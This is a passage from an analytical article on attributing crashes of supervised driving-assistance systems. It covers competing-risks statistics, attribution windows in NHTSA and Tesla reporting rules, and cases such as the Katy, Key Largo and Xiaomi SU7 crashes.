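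*A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks* (Tsiatis, 1975) proves that it is impossible to tell from such data whether T and C are independent, because for any such data, some pair of independent times would have produced them exactly.

The proof constructs that pair. Take the two cause-specific hazards from the data, and invent a crash distance T* with hazard α₁ and an independent takeover distance C* with hazard α₂. The chance that neither has happened by mile t is

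exp(−∫₀ᵗ α₁(u) du) × exp(−∫₀ᵗ α₂(u) du) = S(t),

the same as in the data. Among runs that reach t, the invented crashes occur at rate α₁(t) and the invented takeovers at rate α₂(t), again as in the data. The two cumulative incidences follow from these quantities, so they match too. At no point does the construction require the real T and C to be independent.

A second invented fleet has software that is ten times better and would crash only once per million miles if no one took over. Its drivers ignore the road and take over at random, 49 times per million miles. Like the first fleet, it averages 10 crashes and 490 takeovers in 10 million miles, with the same distribution of run lengths. An analyst who sees only the length of each run and how it ended could not tell the fleets apart even after a billion miles, although without takeovers one AI would crash 10 times per million miles and the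 other once. Statisticians say that such data do not identify the AI's own crash rate.

Tsiatis points out a trap for researchers who assume independence, fit a model and are pleased when it matches the observed deaths. A model with independent times can always match them, so the match is no evidence of independence. His numerical example has two risks of death whose joint survival function is

P(Y₁ > t₁, Y₂ > t₂) = exp(−0.1t₁ − 0.2t₂ − 0.02t₁t₂).

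If the first risk were the only one, 37 percent of individuals would survive to age 10. A calculation that assumes the two risks are independent gives 14 percent, even when done without error. It overstates the risk in this example because individuals who would escape one cause for a long time tend to die early of the other. Drivers who take over just before a crash create the opposite dependence, so the same calculation makes the AI look too safe.

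Other data can help distinguish the fleets, such as what happened after the takeovers and what the cameras recorded before them. Economists studying competing events have also looked to factors that affect the timing of both. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (Heckman and Honoré, 1989) gives conditions, for two standard families of models, under which such factors remove the ambiguity Tsiatis found.

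Akhmedov (2026), in *Refutable Exclusion Restrictions in Competing Risks with Categorical Covariates*, needs only two yes-or-no factors, provided that one affects only T and the other only C. The method also assumes a family of formulas for how T and C depend on each other, with a single unknown strength θ. Let π₀₀, π₀₁, π₁₀ and π₁₁ be the shares of runs still going at some distance under the four combinations of the factors. The assumptions then require

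φ_θ(π₀₀) + φ_θ(π₁₁) − φ_θ(π₀₁) − φ_θ(π₁₀) = 0,

where φ_θ is a known function for each θ. If both factors have an effect, only one value of θ satisfies the equation, and with θ the analyst can recover the separate distributions of T and C over the distances that the data cover. In the special case of independence, φ is minus the logarithm, and the equation means that the two factors multiply the chance of still running independently of each other.

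For cars, one factor could be whether the driver slept well, which should affect C but not T. A factor that affects only T is much harder to find. For example, a software update that removes errors also removes reasons to take over, so it changes C as well.

Sources differ on how far such assumptions can be checked. *Nonparametric regression with dependent censoring or competing risks* (2026) describes any restriction that narrows the bounds as untestable. Akhmedov shows that data can contradict this combination of assumptions, although a contradiction does not reveal which assumption is wrong.

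### A race between takeover and impact

A multi-state model describes a fleet run in more detail than its distance and ending. It represents the run as a set of states, with a hazard for each move between them. The car starts in normal running, until either the driver makes a precautionary takeover or the system makes a dangerous error. After an error, either the driver takes over or the car crashes. If the driver takes over first, the car enters another state, under human control but still in danger, which ends in recovery or a crash.

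T and C depend strongly on each other when measured in miles because crashes and many takeovers follow the same errors and therefore cluster at the same places. But once an error has begun, the time to impact and the driver's reaction time might well be independent.

Suppose they are, and that both are exponentially distributed, the impact with mean m_I and the reaction with mean m_R. The hazards are then 1/m_I and 1/m_R per second, and the driver wins with probability

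(1/m_R) / (1/m_R + 1/m_I) = m_I / (m_I + m_R).

With a mean time to impact of 9 seconds and a mean reaction time of 1 second, drivers take over before impact in 9 of 10 dangerous errors, which matches the fleet's 90 takeovers per 100. If the mean reaction time rose to 3 seconds, they would take over in time in 9 of 12, or 75 percent. Crashes with the system on would increase from 10 to 25 per 100 errors, and the fleet's crash rate would increase from 1.0 to 2.5 per million miles. Manual driving has a rate of 2.0, so the same software would go from looking twice as safe as a human driver to looking more dangerous than one.

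This result depends on how much the times vary as well as on their averages. If every impact took exactly 9 seconds and every reaction exactly 3, the driver would always take over in time. Crashes happen when a slow reaction coincides with an error that quickly leads to impact, so a fleet could have more crashes even if its average reaction time stayed the same.

If the logs marked the start of each dangerous error, the ordinary calculation would work again within the race between takeover and impact. With a mean reaction time of 1 second, the 100 races last 0.9 seconds each on average, or 90 seconds in total, and contain 10 impacts. That is one impact per 9 seconds, which is the correct hazard without takeovers. But this calculation requires the reaction time and the time to impact to be independent, and drivers probably react faster to more urgent errors. Wang and Zhou found that disengagement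 becomes more likely as the closing speed becomes excessive for the gap, which suggests such a dependence. Tsiatis's result then applies to the race too, because we cannot detect that dependence from a record of which event came first and when.

The risk of a crash can keep rising after a takeover. Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. They measured time-to-collision, the time until the vehicles would touch if their speeds stayed the same. In 78.5 percent of these takeovers, time-to-collision fell lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, average time-to-collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after disengagement. A model that stopped at the takeover would miss this period.

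In the fleet, 12 of the 90 takeovers after dangerous errors fail to prevent the crash. If slower drivers failed at the same rate, 10 of their 75 takeovers would end in a crash, and the number of crashes per 100 errors would rise from 22 to 35. In reality they would probably fail more often, because a car approaching a concrete barrier has less time left the longer the driver waits. The model misses this effect because it uses exponential times, which have no memory, so a driver who takes over after 4 seconds has as much time left, on average, as one who takes over after half a second.

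### Better software or better supervision

Suppose a fleet whose drivers are slow to take over has 25 crashes with the system on in one year and 10 the next, over 10 million miles each year. At least three changes could explain the drop.

| | Dangerous errors | Mean time to impact | Mean reaction time | Crashes with the system on | Crashes per million miles, AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 | 9 s | 3 s | 25 | 10 |
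| Fewer errors | 40 | 9 s | 3 s | 10 | 4 |
| Faster drivers | 100 | 9 s | 1 s | 10 | 10 |
| Errors that develop more slowly | 100 | 27 s | 3 s | 10 | 10 |

The crash rate with the system on falls by 60 percent in all three cases, but only a reduction in errors would make the car safer without a driver. Errors that develop more slowly are a real improvement in the software and valuable in supervised cars, because drivers have longer to react, but a driverless car would still crash just as often, slightly later each time.

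The number of takeovers could help distinguish the three cases. It would fall by 45 if the software made fewer errors and rise by 15 in the other two cases. But the fleet also has 400 precautionary takeovers a year, and a modest change in the drivers' mood could shift that number enough to hide the difference.

The crash rate can rise even when the software improves. Suppose a fleet starts with 100 dangerous errors, a mean time to impact of 9 seconds, and attentive drivers who take 1 second on average to react. The expected number of crashes is 10. An update then halves the errors to 50, but the drivers relax and their mean reaction time rises to 3 seconds. A quarter of the errors now lead to a crash before the driver takes over, so the expected number of crashes rises to 12.5, even though the AI alone would crash half as often as before.

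## How long after a takeover a crash still counts

Fifteen of the fleet's crashes happened after the driver had taken over. Whether they count against the system depends on the attribution window. With a window of zero, only crashes with the system on at impact count. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dossier supporting its application to sell Full Self-Driving in Europe, counts a crash against the system if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before impact. NHTSA's Standing General Order covers crashes in which the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact.

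These rules can classify the same crash differently. Elon Musk replied to the Houston lawsuit that the driver had switched the system off four seconds before the crash. Judged by who had control at impact, it was a human crash. Under the rule Tesla uses in its own statistics, it counts as a crash with Full Self-Driving engaged, as long as the impact was hard enough for the car to record a collision.

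### The same fleet under three rules

| System on | Crashes, system | Crashes, manual | System rate per million miles | Manual rate per million miles | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At impact | 10 | 35 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 0.29 |
| Within 5 seconds | 19 | 26 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 0.73 |
| Within 30 seconds | 25 | 20 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.25 |

Every row contains the same 45 crashes. When crashes are counted by who or what was in control at impact, the system looks more than three times as safe as manual driving. With a 30-second window, it looks 25 percent more dangerous. The ratio changes quickly because each crash added to the system's total is also subtracted from the manual total. The system looks safer if the window includes up to 12 of the 15 crashes that followed a takeover, and more dangerous if it includes 13 or more.

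Comparing the system with a national average avoids part of this swing, because a few crashes in one fleet barely change a national rate. Against a fixed rate of 2.0, the ratios would be 0.5, 0.95 and 1.25. If crashes outside the window count as manual, the choice of window therefore matters most in the comparison Tesla prefers, between its cars with the system on and its cars under manual control.

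Both windows include some crashes caused by the takeover itself. A five-second window adds 9 crashes, of which 7 followed a dangerous error and 2 resulted from precautionary takeovers. Extending the window to 30 seconds adds 5 more crashes that followed an error and 1 more that a driver caused. So 3 of the 25 crashes counted against the system under the 30-second window would not have happened if the driver had not taken over.

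No window, however long, can count the 78 crashes that the drivers prevented, because a prevented crash has no impact to count back from. The AI alone would crash 10 times per million miles, but the 30-second rule gives a rate only a quarter as high. If all 90 takeovers after dangerous errors succeeded, the 30-second window would add only the 3 crashes that drivers caused. The rate would fall to 1.3 per million miles, even though the software made just as many dangerous errors.

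### The reasons for 30 seconds and for five

NHTSA restated its position in May 2026, when it asked the White House budget office to renew the reporting requirement for three years. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) keeps the 30-second threshold to allow for the handoff between automated and manual control and for mode confusion, in which a driver is wrong about what the car is doing by itself. The agency also says a different threshold would make new reports hard to compare with old ones. It invites research on the threshold, which it will reconsider when it turns the order into a permanent regulation.

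The notice contains no data showing that 30 seconds is better than 15 or 60. The better argument for a long window is the purpose of the order, which NHTSA describes as an early-warning mechanism for finding defects, not a scorecard for comparing technologies. An investigator can set aside an irrelevant report but cannot look into a crash that nobody reported. A published crash rate has no such review, so it keeps any error from crashes that the window wrongly includes or excludes.

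Tesla explains its five seconds as the time drivers need to recognise a hazard and take control. It says the rule also captures crashes in which the driver switches the system off, or it switches itself off, shortly before impact. The rule is a real improvement on counting only crashes in which the system is in control at impact, and it recovers 7 of the 12 reassigned failures in the fleet. Tesla has also used the same five seconds in the driver's favour in its Safety Score, which predicts collisions from an owner's driving habits. An earlier formula for the score left out all driving with the system on and the five seconds after it went off, according to Tesla's *Previous Safety Score Versions*.

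Koopman objects that drivers can need much longer than five seconds to perceive and respond to an unexpected high-risk situation. He expects that a 30-second window would reveal more crashes that the system may have contributed to, and he considers Tesla's choice of five seconds biased in the company's favour.

In most takeovers, the driver's response time, which both sides cite, passes while the system is still on. For example, a driver might take eight seconds to notice a stopped truck and then grab the wheel one second before hitting it. Either window would include that crash. A slow response puts a crash outside the five-second window only when it comes after the system has turned off. This can happen if the system switches itself off and the driver starts to react only then, or if the driver takes over promptly but needs time to understand the situation the system has left, such as a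 car halfway across a junction on a red light.

Mode confusion has the same effect. A driver who cancels the automatic steering without noticing may believe for several seconds that the car is still steering. In the part of its Autopilot investigation (EA22002) that relied on detailed vehicle data, NHTSA found 55 crashes in which the driver had apparently cancelled the steering by accident. In 43 of them, the crash came less than five seconds later. A five-second window might miss the other 12, although NHTSA does not say how much later they came. Cruise control was still holding the car's speed in all 55, so an analyst who required both steering and speed control to be on at impact would have excluded every one.

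### What carmakers, insurers and consumer advocates asked for

NHTSA invited comments in March 2026 and received fourteen. The main challenge to the window came from the carmakers' trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation. In its *Public Comments* (2026), the Alliance asks NHTSA to shorten the window from 30 seconds to five, in line with the European rule, and to end the reporting of Level 2 crashes altogether.

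The European rule is paragraph 7.2.1.1 of UN Regulation 171, which covers driver assistance. The text on EUR-Lex requires a manufacturer to notify the authorities of any safety-critical occurrence it learns of if the system was on at the time or in the preceding five seconds. The manufacturer must then investigate whether the system's operation was related to the incident and submit the result. At least once a year, it must also report how many such occurrences it knows of and how far its cars drove with the system active. The five-second limit is therefore only a threshold for opening an inquiry into the cause. The alliance's letter cites this threshold but does not propose the inquiry. If NHTSA granted both of the alliance's requests, the five-second rule would apply in the United States only to automated driving systems, which Regulation 171 does not cover.

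The alliance's main complaint is the workload, because its members have to check every crash they hear about in case it is reportable. Under a separate early-warning rule, manufacturers submitted an average of about 18,000 claims and notices a year from 2018 to 2022, though not all involved cars with driver assistance. A shorter window would barely reduce this checking, because a company would still have to find out when the system was last on. Companies would have fewer reports to write, however, and NHTSA estimates that each takes about two hours.

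The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2026) wants the reporting form to state which level of automation was in use immediately before impact, in addition to whether the system was on within 30 seconds of it. It did not ask for a different window. Researchers could then pick out the crashes in which a person was driving just before impact and calculate both the top and bottom rows of the fleet's table from the same reports. To calculate a five-second rate, they would also need to know when the system turned off.

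The institute's own research shows how researchers might use such a field. For a forthcoming comparison of Level 4 cars with human drivers, IIHS excluded a quarter of the separate records it examined because the car was under manual control, the incident was not on a public road, or it was not a crash. Excluding manual driving makes sense if the operator had been driving all along, but if the operator had just taken over, it removes failures from the system's record that were reassigned to the operator.

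Consumer Reports (2026) supported the renewal and proposed no change to the window. It was concerned that a company only has to report crashes it learns about. The group cites an investigation of two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's driver assistance system. Ford learned of one from a social media post two weeks later, and of the other when federal investigators contacted it a month later. Changing the length of the window would not bring in crashes that the company never hears about. Tesla collects more data from its cars than most manufacturers, but NHTSA found that it largely receives crash data only when an airbag or similar device has gone off. Only 18 percent of police-reported crashes include an airbag deployment.

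In the end, NHTSA left the order unchanged. It kept the Level 2 reports, which it says have informed many investigations, and declined to add mileage or near misses.

### How long the danger lasts

The right window length depends on how long a dangerous error takes to become a crash. In a reassigned failure, the human takes over after the error begins, so the time from takeover to impact can't be longer than the time from error to impact. If nearly all errors led to a crash within 10 seconds, a 10-second window would include nearly all reassigned failures.

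In its Autopilot investigation, NHTSA was able to estimate how long an attentive driver would have seen the hazard in 109 crashes where the front of a Tesla struck something in its path. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, including 19 where it was visible for ten seconds or more, and for less than two seconds in only 8. By this rough measure, a driver could have taken over more than five seconds before impact in over half of the crashes. If a driver had done so and still crashed, Tesla's rule would have attributed the crash to the driver.

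However, few drivers reacted that early. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2022) describes 16 crashes at first-responder and road-maintenance scenes. In the crashes with video, the scene would have been visible for an average of eight seconds. In the 11 crashes with more detailed data, no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact. Autopilot gave up control on average less than one second before impact, so a typical crash of this kind would count under either a five-second or a 30-second window, but might not count if Autopilot had to be in control at impact.

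These crashes probably understate the need for a longer window. Investigators looked at crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use during or leading up to the crash. People would have been less likely to allege this if the driver had taken control 20 seconds before the crash.

Wang and Zhou's recordings of ordinary takeovers also suggest that the danger is brief, with a median of about 2.1 seconds. But the recordings cover only takeovers behind another vehicle, not at junctions or on bends. Observation also ended after at most five seconds, so the data cannot show how many conflicts last ten seconds.

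A study of manual driving covers longer periods. Congress had asked NHTSA how many seconds of pre-crash data a car's event data recorder, the equivalent of an aircraft's black box, should save. The rule at the time required five. Researchers at Virginia Tech used recordings of everyday driving to measure how long drivers' actions before a crash or near-crash lasted, and NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) reports the results.

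| Type of crash | What the researchers timed | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | Time to closest approach | 4.5 s | 12.3 s |
| Intersection | Approach and crossing | 12.6–15.1 s | 16.0–18.6 s |
| Road departure | Drift out of lane to recovery | 3.2 s | 6.0 s |

These figures suggest that the best window depends on the type of crash, although they come from cars driven by people and are not takeover times. Five seconds covers most drifts out of a lane but barely half of the rear-end cases. A driver approaching an intersection could make a mistake well over five seconds before a collision. If software errors develop at a similar pace, a window of about 20 seconds would cover at least nine in ten of them, and NHTSA's 30 seconds would leave some margin.

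The study led NHTSA to require 20 seconds of recording instead of five, with ten readings a second instead of two. Manufacturers were to comply by September 2027, but the carmakers' alliance and two other organisations asked the agency to reconsider, and NHTSA (2025) proposed a delay to September 2028 with a gradual introduction. Even the new recorders will not cover all of a 30-second window. The rule extends the recording of seven measurements, such as speed, braking and steering, but these don't include whether driver assistance was on, so investigators will still depend on the manufacturer's logs for that.

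### The cost of a longer window

A longer window also includes more crashes that have nothing to do with the system. Suppose a driver switches it off in the normal way at the end of a motorway, and 25 seconds later another car runs into the back of hers. Under the 30-second rule this counts as a crash with the system on.

The expected number of such coincidences is

N × λ × v × w,

where N is the number of routine disengagements, λ the manual crash rate per mile, v the speed and w the length of the window. At 40 miles per hour, a car travels a third of a mile in 30 seconds. After a million routine disengagements, the cars have covered about 333,000 miles within the window. At the manual rate of 2.0 crashes per million miles, that distance produces about 0.67 unrelated crashes. A five-second window would produce 0.11.

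If the fleet's trips average 10 miles, its 10 million miles with the system on will end in about a million routine disengagements. The 30-second rule would then attribute 25.67 crashes to the system instead of 25 and leave 19.33 manual crashes instead of 20, raising the ratio from 1.25 to 1.33. Most of this small error disappears if the analyst also moves the 333,000 miles driven in those 30-second windows from the manual exposure to the system's, which brings the ratio to 1.24.

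The error would be larger if drivers often switched the system off just before difficult stretches, such as busy car parks or slip roads. At ten times the average crash rate, a million disengagements would be followed by 6.7 unrelated crashes within 30 seconds. The fleet has five reassigned failures between five and 30 seconds after a takeover. At the average crash rate, those 25 seconds add 0.56 unrelated crashes, so the crash rate after routine disengagements would have to be nine times the average for the longer window to add as many unrelated crashes as reassigned failures.

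As the software improves, unrelated crashes make up a larger share of those counted. With a tenth as many dangerous errors and equally skilful drivers, the fleet would have only 0.5 reassigned failures in those 25 seconds, but still 0.56 unrelated crashes. A window that suits today's driver assistance may therefore count mostly unrelated crashes in a much better system.

Medical researchers make a similar choice when they decide how long after a treatment to keep counting harm. Hospitals commonly report how many patients die within 30 days of an operation, including those who die after leaving the hospital. If only deaths in hospital counted, a hospital could improve its record by discharging dying patients sooner. Similarly, if only crashes with the system in control at impact counted, a carmaker could improve its rate by having the system switch off a moment before. In drug trials, researchers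 usually keep recording side effects for some time after the last dose, and they often base that period on how quickly the drug leaves the body. If the amount halves every day, about 3 percent is left after five days, and a side effect that first appears a month later probably has another cause.

No published figure shows how long a dangerous position on the road keeps raising the risk of a crash, but a manufacturer could estimate this from its own crashes. Vaccine researchers often compare how frequently an illness occurs in the weeks after a dose with how frequently the same people have it at other times. In the same way, an analyst could plot crashes by the number of seconds since the system went off and see when they fall to the ordinary manual level. In the fleet, with a million routine disengagements, that level is about 0.022 crashes per second. The drivers have 9 crashes in the first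 five seconds after a takeover, or 1.8 per second, and 6 in the next 25, or 0.24 per second. The later figure is still about eleven times the ordinary level, so a five-second cutoff is too short for this fleet. To find where the excess ends, the analyst would also need data on crashes a minute or more after takeovers, which the Standing General Order does not collect.

### Real crashes with the system off at impact

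The choice of rule affects how many crashes are counted in NHTSA's reports on automated driving systems. *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (Espeland, 2026) describes 1,493 crashes between July 2021 and June 2025 in which such a system was on at some point in the 30 seconds before the crash. Of these, 1,437 involved light vehicles.

| Light-vehicle crashes | 2021 (from July) | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (to June) |
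|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 65 | 148 | 295 | 495 | 434 |
| No safety driver | 5% | 14% | 70% | 84% | 89% |
| Safety driver, system on at impact | 57% | 66% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Safety driver, system off at impact | 39% | 21% | 9% | 6% | 4% |

The share of crashes with the system off at impact fell from 39 to 4 percent because most of the crashes now involve cars with nobody at the wheel to take over. Among crashes with a safety driver aboard, the share was roughly 40 percent in both 2021 and 2025, though the later figure rests on only about 43 crashes and rounded percentages.

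The choice of rule therefore affects the trend as well as the total. Between the second half of 2021 and the first half of 2025, the number of crashes grew nearly sevenfold under the 30-second rule, but about tenfold if only crashes with the system on at impact are counted. The narrower count leaves out more than a third of the early crashes but hardly any of the recent ones. The window has not become less important in this way for Level 2 cars, which always have a driver.

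Espeland also separates crashes in which the safety driver had intentionally switched the system off. In same-direction sideswipes, the automated car struck the other vehicle in 8 of 24 crashes after an intentional disengagement, compared with 1 of 30 when a safety driver was aboard and the system was still on, and 8 of 242 when there was no safety driver. If it made no difference whether the system was on or off, a gap as wide as the one between 8 of 24 and 1 of 30 would arise by chance less than 0.5% of the time.

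The safety drivers may have taken over because the car was already moving toward another vehicle, but done so too late. Or they may have swerved away from one hazard and into the car beside them. The counts fit either explanation, and Espeland states that the presentation contains no safety claims.

Some crashes within the window are caused by neither the automated system nor the operator. In one report that Espeland quotes, an automated car stopped in a parking lot because another vehicle was backing toward it. The operator took over and reversed to get out of the way, but the other vehicle kept coming, hit the front of the car and drove off. This counts as an automated driving system crash under the 30-second rule and as a human crash if classified by who was in control at impact, even though the other driver caused it.

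## When the takeover itself causes the crash

An attribution window can show only whether the AI was on shortly before a crash. People often treat this as the same question as whether the AI's behaviour caused the harm, or who is legally responsible. Three of the invented fleet's crashes fall within the 30-second window even though drivers caused them, and in real crashes the cause is harder to determine.

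### The accelerator in Katy, Texas

On the evening of June 19, 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and drove into a house, killing 76-year-old Martha Avila. The driver told investigators that the car had been driving itself and that he had passed out. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) preliminary account, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (July 2026), the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised) but overrode it before the crash by pressing the accelerator to 100 percent. The car was going faster than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone.

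According to the criminal complaint described in Electrek's *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter in Katy crash*, the driver first pressed the accelerator as the car approached a stop sign, and the car went through the intersection. Seconds later the system signalled and began steering left, toward his next delivery. He pressed the accelerator again and the car went straight on. The pedal stayed down for about six seconds, and he did not touch the brake in the final minute. Investigators found no mechanical fault, and medical tests showed no sign of a seizure, stroke or heart attack, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (2026). Prosecutors have charged him with manslaughter. FOX 26 Houston's *Katy Tesla crash* reports that Avila's family is suing both him and Tesla, alleging that defects in the driver assistance contributed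 to the crash.

Whether the system was on at impact depends on what an override does. In Tesla's older Autopilot, pressing the accelerator overrode the cruise control but left the automatic steering on. Marquette University Law School's *Updates on the Latest High-Profile Tesla Crash* (2026) therefore says the word "overridden" is probably somewhat misleading, though it notes that Full Self-Driving may work differently. Electrek says Full Self-Driving also keeps steering while the driver controls the speed. The NTSB's account does not mention who or what was steering.

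The crash could therefore go into the statistics in two ways:

| Treatment of the final press of the accelerator | System on at impact | Within 5 seconds | Within 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| System stays on | System crash | System crash | System crash |
| System goes off when the press begins, about 6 seconds before impact | Human crash | Human crash | System crash |

Six seconds is so close to five that a small difference in how the log marks the start of the press could also change the result under the five-second rule.

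An analyst judging the cause has to ask what would have happened without the override. If the complaint is right, the car would have turned left at an ordinary speed and nobody would have been hurt. In that case, the crash resembles the three in the fleet that followed precautionary takeovers, and it belongs in a crash rate for the driver and the system together but not in an estimate of how the AI would do alone.

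Electrek asks instead whether the crash would have happened if the man had been driving without the software. It suspects that he pressed the wrong pedal in a panic, and that he had learned to keep a foot ready over the accelerator because the software was hesitant. Prosecutors believe he overrode the system on purpose, and cite searches on his phone such as "Tesla fsd too timid". According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, wrote that the accelerator was still pressed after the crash. A deliberate press, a mistaken one and a loss of consciousness could all produce similar pedal data.

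### Benavides v. Tesla

The driver also had his foot on the accelerator in a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida, that led to a $243 million verdict against Tesla. George McGee was driving his Model S with Autopilot on, which limited the car to 45 mph on that road. He pressed the accelerator to reach 62 mph, dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing next to it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

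The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) lists the facts both sides agreed on before trial. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it neither braked nor warned McGee about them. Autopilot switched itself off about 1.65 seconds before the collision and recorded no reason. A count based on who was in control at impact would classify this as a human crash, while the five-second and 30-second rules would both classify it as a system crash.

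Those classifications change if pressing the accelerator counts as a takeover. Tesla (2025) argued after the trial that McGee had overridden the cruise control for at least 20 seconds and was therefore driving the car himself. On that view, the crash falls outside a five-second window and might fall outside a 30-second one, because 66 seconds before impact the car displayed a message that the cruise control would not brake, and this message appears only after six seconds of override. But both sides accepted that Autopilot was still engaged to some degree, and the car kept steering. The AI had been off for less than two seconds or for more than a minute, depending on the definition.

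McGee's override made the crash worse but probably did not create the danger, whereas the driver's override in Katy seems to have created it. Tesla's own lawyers say that the 2019 Model S could not stop for a stop sign on its own. If McGee had left the accelerator alone while looking for his phone, the car would probably still have run the stop sign, at 45 mph and with about half the kinetic energy.

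McGee's inattention was a cause too. He admitted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds at 62 mph. The plaintiffs' expert Alan Moore argued that if the car had braked or sounded a warning when it detected the obstacles, it could have avoided the crash or at least slowed down. Tesla replied that its emergency braking was designed only for vehicles ahead in the same lane, and that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented this collision. Moore conceded that McGee might have been distracted by his phone and crashed even without Autopilot. The driver and the system could both have contributed, since a crash can have several causes, and removing any one of them might have prevented it.

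In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent (Marquette University Law School, *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*, 2025). Tesla's share of the compensatory damages was $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). The jury added $200 million in punitive damages. McGee was not a defendant because he had already settled with the plaintiffs.

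Recording this crash in a database as one third of an AI failure would be a mistake. The plaintiffs mainly argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and did too little to keep them attentive. Those are design faults, and they do not show how much the software's driving contributed to the crash. Liability also depends on who is suing. In most states, a driver who was 67 percent responsible and sued Tesla over his own injuries would collect nothing, even if the car had behaved the same way.

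The verdict may still be overturned. The trial judge, Beth Bloom, upheld it in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to overturn the judgment or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory award, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would be about $128 million. No ruling on the appeal appears to be public yet.

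### A takeover one second after the warning

On March 29, 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier on an expressway in Anhui province, China, killing all three students in the car. Roadworks had closed part of the carriageway. According to a timeline Xiaomi published three days later from the car's data, the driver assistance was on and the car was travelling at 116 km/h. At 22:44:24 the system warned of an obstacle ahead and began to slow the car. One second later the driver took over, steered left and pressed the brake pedal about a third of the way. The car hit the barrier between one and three seconds after that, and its last confirmed speed was about 97 km/h.

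The system was off at impact, but the crash would count against it under both the five-second and the 30-second rule. The cause is less clear. A car braking at full force from 116 km/h needs roughly 65 metres to stop on a dry road. This one travelled somewhere between 30 and 90 metres from takeover to impact, and the timestamps, given in whole seconds, are too coarse to narrow that range. A perfect reaction might have prevented the crash at the upper end of the range, but not at the lower end. The timeline, which is Xiaomi's own account, also leaves out when a watchful driver could first have seen the roadworks. No official finding on the cause appears to have been published.

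If the driver had no real chance to stop, the crash was a system failure reassigned to the driver. The driver's steering might have changed the outcome for better or worse. To find out, investigators would have to reconstruct what the system's own braking would have achieved.

### Is a late handover an AI failure?

Crashes like this one suggest that an AI can fail by handing over too late, even if the human makes the last mistake. The argument has five steps:

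1. The AI was driving when it met a hazard that a competent driver would have handled.
2. A person who has to take over needs some minimum time to understand the situation and act.
3. The AI gave a warning, or gave up control, with less than that time left.
4. The person therefore had no reliable way to prevent the crash.
5. If the AI's driving created a danger that the person could no longer avert, the crash is a failure of the AI, whoever had control at impact.

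Defenders of supervised systems object to the third step. They argue that a Level 2 driver is supposed to watch the road all the time, so the time available starts when the hazard becomes visible, and a warning is only extra help. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla's appeal, also cites this duty and adds that punishing a company for what a reckless driver does with a safety feature will discourage other companies from offering such features.

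The objection is strong in McGee's case, because 11 seconds is plenty of time for a driver who is watching the road. It is weaker for the Xiaomi crash unless the roadworks were visible well before the warning. It would fail for a Level 3 system, whose driver is allowed to stop watching until the system issues a takeover request. In Katy the argument fails at its first step, because the software was apparently making an ordinary turn when the driver accelerated.

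The plaintiffs in *Benavides* answered this objection by arguing that a manufacturer that relies on its drivers must expect some of them to be careless and design for it. McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention in the three months he owned the car, each of which disabled the automatic steering for the rest of the drive. He frequently pulled over, put the car in park, and then resumed using Autopilot. Tesla's lawyers responded that a company does not insure the world against reckless drivers, and that giving someone an opportunity to be careless is not the same as causing a crash.

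This dispute matters for liability and for the combined safety of the driver and system, but it has little bearing on how the AI would do alone. If a system is designed to leave stop signs to the driver, running one doesn't violate its specification, but it would still be dangerous in a car with no driver. A company that says the driver was supposed to catch the error accepts that the system made one.

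### Blaming the nearest human

The last person to take over from an automated system can be blamed for an accident even if they had only limited control over the system. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, names this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the human absorbs the blame and protects the reputation of the technology.

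One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft could still fly, but the pilot at the controls pulled its nose up until it stalled. In the narrow sense, the takeover caused the crash. Elish argues that accounts that blame only pilot error leave out that years of automated flying had given the pilots less practice at flying by hand, and that the cockpit's signals were confusing.

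Some coverage of the Katy crash drew conclusions from the driver's override that the NTSB had not reached. Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* attributed to the NTSB a finding that the acceleration had disabled the system, although the agency's page uses only the word "overrode". The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* concluded that the finding clears the software. The headline of *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother's living room* (Condon, 2026) went further, stating that investigators had found that a human was steering. The NTSB had published no finding about the steering and was still working to determine the probable cause.

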